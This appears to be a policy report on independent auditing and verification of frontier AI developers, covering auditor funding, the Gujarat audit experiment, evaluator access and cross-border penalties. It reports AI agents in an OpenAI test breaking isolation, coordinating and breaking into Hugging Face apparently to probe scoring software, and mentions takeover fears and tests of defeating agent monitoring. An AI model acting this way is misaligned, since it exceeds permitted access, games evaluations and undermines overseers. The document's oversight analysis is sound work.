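Critics usually say that such a body should be independent. This could mean that outsiders write the standards, that developers don't choose their own auditors, or that an auditor's income doesn't depend on the developer it checks. An arrangement can have one kind of independence without the others. If a regulator writes a strict standard but each developer hires its own auditor, the developer can look for a lenient auditor. If a lottery assigns the auditors but the developers wrote the standard, honest auditors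 may confirm that everyone has met a weak standard.

Current arrangements differ a lot in who writes the standards, but none clearly stops developers from choosing their own auditors.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standards | Who selects the auditor or evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company, with shared best practices | The company | The company |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts whom the Commission's AI Office appointed, under a binding law | The developer | The developer |
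| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Congress and a new under secretary of commerce | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | The developer |
| Standards Authority, as reported | The Authority, which developers would found and fund | Not settled, though the Authority would certify auditors | Not settled |

California's new laws would help a developer identify credible auditors but also leave the choice to the developer.

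### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

Nine days after Hassabis published his framework, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a response, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the US standards institute, and Kat Duffy works on digital policy at the Council. They accept that a body like FINRA could work, but they identify five questions that its designers haven't answered.

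- Can the body stay independent of the companies that fund it? FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest of their own over time, which the critique calls "composition drift".
- How will it handle secrets? FINRA's examiners have never discovered anything that was itself a national security asset. An AI evaluator might discover a new way to attack a power grid, and foreign spies would target a body with early access to every frontier model.
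- Will anyone abroad accept its findings? Allied governments may not want an American, industry-funded body to set international standards. The public may not trust tests that ignore jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Will it have access and skilled staff? Developers currently grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and they employ many of the people who know how to test these models.
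- Can anyone measure the risk well enough? Tests go out of date quickly, and a certificate for one version of a model says little about the next.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate specification, infrastructure and evaluation, three kinds of work that Hassabis's body would combine. In a test of hacking skill, the specification would define what counts as dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The infrastructure would be the simulated network and the software that records each attempt. The evaluation would involve running the model and interpreting the result.

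Developers could pay for the infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds shared AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. The research organisation RAND would provide national security expertise, and groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology would provide knowledge of civil rights. But "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the specifications.

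This division protects the most political decision, how much danger is too much. But the infrastructure is not entirely neutral, because whoever builds the simulated network decides how hard it is to break into. Someone outside the industry would need to check the network before evaluators relied on it.

Neutral money will also be hard to find. A strict version of the rule would exclude grants from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. Even Tabassi's employer, the Brookings Institution, discloses unrestricted donations from Google and Meta. Such gifts are much less worrying than a fee for a particular audit, but they show how few well-staffed institutions have no connection to the industry.

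A more practical rule may be to make funding compulsory, as the US did for accounting standards. Until 2002 the US board that writes these standards relied partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies. Congress then replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies. The money still comes from business, but a company that dislikes a new standard can't stop paying. A levy on frontier developers would work the same way, although it would need a law.

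Without a law, the nearest substitute may be the critique's proposal that developers sign agreements combining several years of funding with access to their models, including those they use only internally. Developers then couldn't quietly withdraw either.

### What happened when issuers paid for credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the best grade is AAA. Investors originally paid rating agencies for ratings, but in 1970 the agencies began charging bond issuers instead, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. This arrangement is called the issuer-pays model. One common explanation for the change is that cheap photocopying had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying for them.

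In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans into mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. Banks needed high ratings to sell these securities widely, and they could hire whichever rating agency offered the highest one. The combined revenue of the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

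Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which repackaged those securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. It gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, more than half of those it rated.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's knew by 2006 that many high-risk borrowers were falling behind, but kept giving mortgage products investment-grade ratings for another six months, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. They later cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these products to junk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that on one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded, or warned it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage-backed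 securities and 1,900 CDOs.

The agencies replied that the fall in house prices had surprised almost everyone. This is a reasonable defence, since agencies paid by investors might have made the same mistake. But it doesn't explain the findings of two studies summarised in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged CDOs more accurately than its ratings team, which had closer ties to the business. The agency had people who could do the work well, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain its errors.

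AI auditors could depend even more on their clients because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Companies that use AI models could pay for the audits instead, as investors once paid for ratings, but they would also be tempted to let others pay and then read the results.

Congress did little to change who pays the credit rating agencies when it reformed financial regulation in 2010, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Panel credit raters triggered financial crisis*. A Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by accuracy. AI auditors would be harder to rank by the disasters they had missed, since there might be only a few.

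### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers found a way to measure auditors' accuracy without waiting for disasters. Since 1996, certain heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year. The rules for auditors looked strict. The state regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

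However, the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants in the experiment's control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

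- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

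Auditors under the old system badly underreported pollution. In the control group, they reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers who checked found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of control-group readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Such false reports were about 80% less common under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better people.

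Average pollution at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. Most of the drop came from cleaner waste water at the dirtiest plants. The estimated drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had less reason to improve.

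The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial didn't test a pool funded by the industry. The regulator was also willing to act on what it learned, having cut off water or electricity to roughly 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have changed less if nobody had punished the polluters.

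Even so, this is the best evidence available on how to choose and pay an auditor. It also suggests that licensing and rotation, which Gujarat already had, do little while the client chooses and pays the auditor.

Parts of the Gujarat system would be easy to copy for AI. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model and some of those have worked for developers. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year. A public body could still exclude auditors with conflicts of interest and choose at random from the rest.

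Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy, because it requires a correct answer to compare with the auditor's. Engineers can measure the dust in a chimney, but two good evaluators could disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. At first, pay could depend on simpler facts, such as whether a person examined every serious alert. Nguyen and colleagues similarly advise certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and saying openly that early evaluations are provisional.

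They also want stable careers for evaluators and rules about conflicts of interest. An auditor paid from a central pool may still go easy on a developer she hopes to work for next year.

### Who is missing from the table

Even an honest auditor will usually find only what the standard requires her to look for. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", Hürriyet Daily News reports. People outside the labs would like to know which of these decisions they will help make.

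In the Brookings article, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, would accept the companies' Evian offer only with outside participation and enforcement. These two conditions depend on each other, because enforcement without outside members could turn the companies' own preferences into law. Wheeler also wants standards for how companies behave in the market, such as whether they let other developers connect to their systems and buy computing power on fair terms. The companies are unlikely to propose those rules. But a safety body that also regulated competition would have more to argue about and might take longer to agree on a test for bioweapons.

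The Security Council's September briefing shows how narrow the discussion can get. Bengio was the only briefer from outside the industry, and apart from member states' representatives, no women and nobody from the Global South spoke. IPS Journal points out that the Council could have invited Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio. The briefing also left out discrimination, jobs and the abuse of women online. Some of that is understandable because the Council deals with peace and security, but that reason would not apply to a permanent standards body.

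Large companies that use AI want a seat too. On 19 November, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. They say businesses like theirs have "so far been left out of the conversation" (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). John Bailey, an adviser to the council, complains that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use the model. He also worries that suddenly shutting down a model could create new dangers where companies have built it into critical systems.

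The complaint about incident reports is persuasive, because a bank can't protect its customers from a fault it doesn't know about. The claim of exclusion is less persuasive. In July, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began recruiting companies for a group that would work with the Trump administration on AI risks. The outreach covered more than 40 companies in banking, energy, airlines and other industries, according to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. That month the government also launched Gold Eagle, an initiative in which developers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure share information about software flaws. A clinic in Nairobi that relies on the same models has no comparable access.

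### What outside members add, and what limits them

Outside members can see harms that a developer's tests don't cover. A model may pass every test for hacking and biological weapons and still give dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili, or reject qualified job applicants because of where they live. The people affected often notice these harms first. A hospital may know that nurses have stopped checking a model's drug doses, which the developer can't learn by testing only the model.

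These groups can't speak for one another, though. If a bank's AI system wrongly closes customers' accounts, the customers suffer most of the harm and the bank may still save money. Businesses that depend on a model also have a reason to oppose withdrawing it, even when withdrawal would be safer for everyone else.

Cost is probably the most ordinary obstacle to taking part. Hassabis expects the tests to change about every quarter, so members would have to review new technical proposals several times a year. A developer can assign a team to the reviews, while a charity may have one person who covers all of AI policy. The standards body could pay outside members and give them their own technical staff. Nguyen and colleagues want reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, along with protected funding to assess effects on rights such as privacy.

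Some decisions require less technical expertise than others. Someone who has never trained a model may be a poor judge of whether a hacking test is realistic, but can competently decide whether patients should learn about a serious incident. The body could separate these questions so that specialists don't decide both.

Confidentiality is harder to manage. A member from a privacy group might learn that an unreleased model is very good at finding people's home addresses, but be unable to warn her own organisation. Members without a security clearance, probably including most foreigners, could not see classified findings. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing unclassified ratings, giving the developer more detailed confidential findings, and restricting the most dangerous details to people with clearance. The board would still need a rule that its unclassified papers contain enough evidence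 for every member to cast an informed vote, because otherwise the cleared members would in effect decide alone.

### Two possible boards

An outside member can also be fully informed but powerless. Whether a seat is a token one depends largely on the voting rules, as two imaginary 15-member boards show. Both have the independent majority that Hassabis wants.

| | Founders' board | Mixed board |
|---|---|---|
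| Members | 8 independent members, 7 from developers | 3 from developers, 2 from business users, 3 from civil society, 3 from governments, 4 independent scientists |
| Who nominates the outsiders | The founding developers | Each group nominates its own members, and scientific academies nominate the scientists |
| Votes needed to make a standard stricter | 10 | 8 |
| Votes needed to relax a standard | 10 | 10 |
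| Who has a majority | The independent members | The 10 members from outside business |
| Who can block a stricter standard | Any 6 of the 7 developers | Any 8 members, so developers and business users would need 3 others |
| Who can overrule the board | Nobody | A public regulator can return a standard that is too weak |

The founders could accurately say that their board has an independent majority, but the developers on it could together block a stricter standard. Even if all eight independent members voted for one, they would need the votes of two developers to pass it.

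On the mixed board, eight of the ten members from outside business could pass a stricter standard without any business votes. Relaxing a standard would take ten votes, so the five business members would have to persuade half of the others. Requiring more votes to relax a standard makes sense if an unsafe release would be harder to undo than an unnecessary delay. Members would also argue about whether a new test was stricter than the old one or just different.

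A more basic weakness of the mixed board is that developers can leave a voluntary body when they lose a vote. If three founders split the budget equally and one left, the body would lose a third of its money and its access to that developer's models. The founders' board gives developers more reason to stay, which may be why a body that starts without a law would begin with something like it. Agreements to provide funding and access for several years would make leaving harder, and a law could make it impossible.

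There is also less evidence for changing boards than for changing how auditors get their work. Outsiders have held a majority on FINRA's board for years, but its former enforcement chief thinks its fines are too low. The Gujarat trial compared two systems fairly and found a large difference in what auditors reported. If developers will accept only one reform at first, assigned auditors with random rechecks are probably the better choice. The auditors would still be applying the developers' standard, but their reports would help outsiders see where that standard was too weak.

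## Whether outsiders can inspect and penalise developers across borders

Even an auditor not chosen by developers can learn only what a developer lets her see. If she works for a foreign government, she may also be unable to act when the developer refuses her access. Any proposal for who should lead has to address both problems, because a rule has little effect on a company that can hide a breach or ignore the penalty.

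### What each level of access reveals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far readers can trust an audit. At the first level, a small team spends a few weeks testing one AI system and accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At the second, auditors spend months reading internal records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests. At the third, they stay for years and can examine any system or decision. At the fourth, they would try to catch a company that was actively deceiving them, using tamper-evident records, checks on the computer chips and unannounced inspections.

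The table roughly matches these levels to what an inspector can see.

| What she can see | What she can conclude | What she could still miss | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company published what it promised | Anything the company left out | Below the first |
| The released model | Whether its safeguards fail under ordinary attacks | Abilities behind the safeguards; models in internal use | Below the first |
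| The model before release, with safeguards switched off | Whether standard tests bring out dangerous abilities | Abilities that only an unusually skilled tester could bring out; other models | First |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the company followed its own rules in the areas she sampled | Areas she didn't sample; deliberate concealment | Second |
| Training runs and computing hardware | Whether the company has hidden a large training run | Extremely sophisticated deception | Third and fourth |

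An accurate audit of one model can still be badly misleading about the company. A developer runs many versions at once, and an internal agent may have far wider permissions than the public chatbot that the auditor tested. Results also go out of date when the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, which could happen the day after the audit.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level one $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. A company with billions in revenue can afford any of these, but nobody yet has the technology or the organisation to carry out the top two. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought third-level audits might be possible by early 2027 and fourth-level ones by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Many of the paper's contributors work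 for organisations that assess AI models, so they could gain from more demand for audits, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

In July, agents using a released and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. Nobody could have found the problem by reading OpenAI's public documents or trying its products. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

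In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about such failures only because companies chose to disclose them. (Freedman runs Fathom, a group that advocates for verification.) This doesn't quite fit the Hugging Face case, because the victim went public first. It fits Anthropic's break-ins much better, since the company discovered them months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records.

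Two non-profits then investigated the OpenAI case. METR evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studies the risk that people lose control of them. They and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Freedman and Hadfield, summarising OpenAI's July disclosure, wrote that the models broke in to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Hiding the answers would not stop an agent with that aim.

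But for anything that happened inside OpenAI, the investigators had to rely on records the company had kept and was willing to share. They arrived after the event and had no legal power to demand more. Even with a complete account of one break-in, they could not know how many others had gone unnoticed. They also had no settled procedure to follow. METR did not publish its own outline of the access such investigations might need until 28 July, after the attack.

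### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, if it was as badly aligned, could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his judgement and not a measurement, but it explains his hurry. His plan has three steps:

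1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside assessors ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step and asked governments to require it of other developers.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
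3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order, but the evaluators come first because they would supply the evidence for everything else. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time. In June he had also called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. By November, he was listing five elements of a federal law: compulsory embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier.

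The third step is the least plausible. Amodei proposes negotiating with China while restricting its supply of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Washington might be able to bargain by offering to relax those restrictions. But Beijing has little reason to admit inspectors under an agreement whose sponsors are also trying to keep its developers behind.

### Who controls the embedded evaluators

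Anthropic chose METR and announced the terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but says it will try to share them when there is a good enough reason. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects.

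Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval before publishing anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

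METR's terms are better than evaluators might have expected a few weeks earlier. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly supported evaluators' editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

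No law requires Anthropic to keep METR as an evaluator, so the company can presumably end the arrangement if it is willing to face criticism. An evaluator that could lose its access has a reason to be tactful, and METR has been unusually open about this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot with several companies, explains that METR let participants leave silently and contested relatively few redactions, partly to protect its relationships with them. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

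OpenAI has done less than Anthropic. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. By 19 October the company had not presented a plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises both companies' commitments but thinks neither is providing the full access it promised, because protecting its secrets turned out to be expensive and annoying.

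Even at Anthropic, METR has less access than auditors would have in a third-level audit, where they could examine any system. METR does meet one of that level's strictest conditions by taking no payment from the companies it assesses, though they let it use their models for free.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In a separate project, METR used this kind of access to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of capabilities.

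METR said that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the overall acceleration of AI development at the company, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could also discuss three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outside tester with access only to Anthropic's products could not have examined any of these models.

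Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the AI R&D speedup would be commercially damaging and would show rivals how to go faster. His reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered. Still, a foreign government would have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check it.

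### Which penalties reach which developers

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, including a duty on companies to fix what the testers find. Four kinds of penalty could enforce this duty.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Which developers it reaches | How a developer can avoid it |
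|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A government with a suitable law, or a private body with a contract | Those with revenue or assets in that country | Keep its assets elsewhere, or treat the fine as a cost |
| Loss of market access | A government, over its own market; large customers | Those that need that market's sales | Give up the market, or publish the model's weights |
| Loss of computing supply | Governments that control chips or host data centres; cloud companies | Those that import chips or rent computers | Stockpile chips, buy domestic ones or rent abroad |
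| Publicity | Anyone with evidence and the freedom to publish it | Those that depend on customers, investors and recruits | Redact the evidence, or rely on a government that doesn't care |

Cutting off computing is the only one of these measures that can physically stop a training run before there is a product to ban. The United States has the most control over it, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and own many of the largest data centres. A few allies have some power too, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. But withholding a machine today would reduce the supply of chips years later, and for every developer, so it is a poor response to one company refusing an audit. Cancelling a developer's cloud contract would be quicker and more precise, but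 the cloud company would lose a major customer, so it would probably act only if its government ordered it to.

Publicising findings about a developer is much cheaper than imposing formal penalties, and it works across borders. METR published its findings two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors were paying close attention. But the effect depends on who reads the findings. A bank might stop doing business with a developer that refused an audit, while an investor who learns that a company is advancing twice as fast as before may want to buy more shares.

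### When a developer refuses a foreign audit

To see how these penalties would work, suppose an American developer's agent gets into an Australian hospital's patient records during an internal test. Australia asks for the agent's full logs and an independent check of the developer's test environments. The developer sends a written summary but refuses both requests.

Australian police could ask the US Justice Department for help, since the two countries have a treaty on criminal investigations. An American court might then order the developer to produce the logs. But investigators would have to be looking into a crime, and it's doubtful that the break-in was one if nobody at the company intended it. The logs would also cover only one incident and wouldn't show whether the company's other test environments were secure.

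Australia could pass a law that fined developers for refusing an audit. The regulator could collect from a developer's Australian business, but American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. A developer with most of its money in California could leave the rest of the fine unpaid and stop doing business in Australia.

Australia could next exclude the developer's models, perhaps from government contracts first and later from the whole market. As with the plan for middle powers to pool their markets, the threat would be serious only if others, such as the EU and Japan, joined in. Australia could do little about the developer's computing supply, because the chips and data centres are in other countries.

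A foreign government would probably do better by asking Washington to order the audit. Washington might agree for an ally, but it has no law designed for this unless Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act. It could also side with the developer. The June access directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order could bar a foreign inspector from a model altogether.

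A likely compromise is for an evaluator whom both sides trust to read the logs in California and send Australia her conclusions. Australia would need a say in choosing her, and she would need the right to report what she hadn't seen. Otherwise, the arrangement would depend on the developer's goodwill. Governments could agree on a list of such evaluators before an incident happens.

If the developer were Chinese and had published its model's weights, Australia would have even fewer options. It couldn't recall the copies, and the developer might earn nothing in Australia. American chip controls might matter to the developer, but the United States already applies them for other reasons, so promising not to impose them wouldn't reward the developer for accepting an audit.

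### What inspectors may be unable to measure or see

Inspectors could get everything they asked for and still disagree about what it meant. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the settings that testers tried. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem gets worse as testers move from a single model to systems of many agents, the kind that attacked Hugging Face.

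A limit on the speed of AI progress would be hard to enforce, as METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress shows. If a rule barred models from improving at more than twice the old rate, METR's estimate of 1.9 times that rate would put Anthropic just inside the limit. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could also have been well over it, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A regulator who wanted to be nearly certain of a breach before imposing a fine would have had to let Anthropic continue. Rules about facts that inspectors can check directly would be much easier to enforce across borders.

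A government may classify the most dangerous findings and keep them from other countries' inspectors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that too much caution about such findings could also leave dangerous abilities unexamined, and the United States might then first learn about them from an adversary. Governments will probably exclude military AI from inspection entirely, as the nuclear powers did with their weapons. A developer could then move its riskiest work into a classified project.

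Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk has suggested that leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults. But they would test only the models they received, and a developer could keep a more capable one for internal use. Detecting this would require records of how the company had used its chips, which it would be least willing to show a competitor.

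### A demonstration that could settle the dispute

Experiments could test much of what people dispute about verification. Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to pilot the two highest levels of audit. The most informative pilot would include deliberate cheating. A developer's staff, supervised by a neutral referee, would plant violations such as an unreported training run, an altered log and an agent with forbidden internet access. Inspectors from several countries would then look for the violations without knowing how many there were. METR has already run a smaller, related test, in which a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents.

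If inspectors found all 10 planted violations, the referee could be 95% confident that their detection rate was at least 74%. Finding all 30 in a larger test would raise that minimum to about 90%. The smaller test would be enough in the earlier example of a $4 billion early release, where a fine and withdrawal together deterred the developer once the chance of detection passed about 67%. The referee would also have to count false alarms, since a government won't accept inspectors who regularly accuse innocent companies.

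The pilot could begin with an old model on a small group of chips, so that the developer risked few secrets. If foreign inspectors missed most violations even in this test, an agreement that depended on finding hidden training runs would be premature. If they succeeded, they could repeat the test on current models in the United States, and then in China if its government allowed it. A government that still refused inspections could no longer say that they don't work, and would have to defend its refusal on grounds of secrecy or sovereignty.
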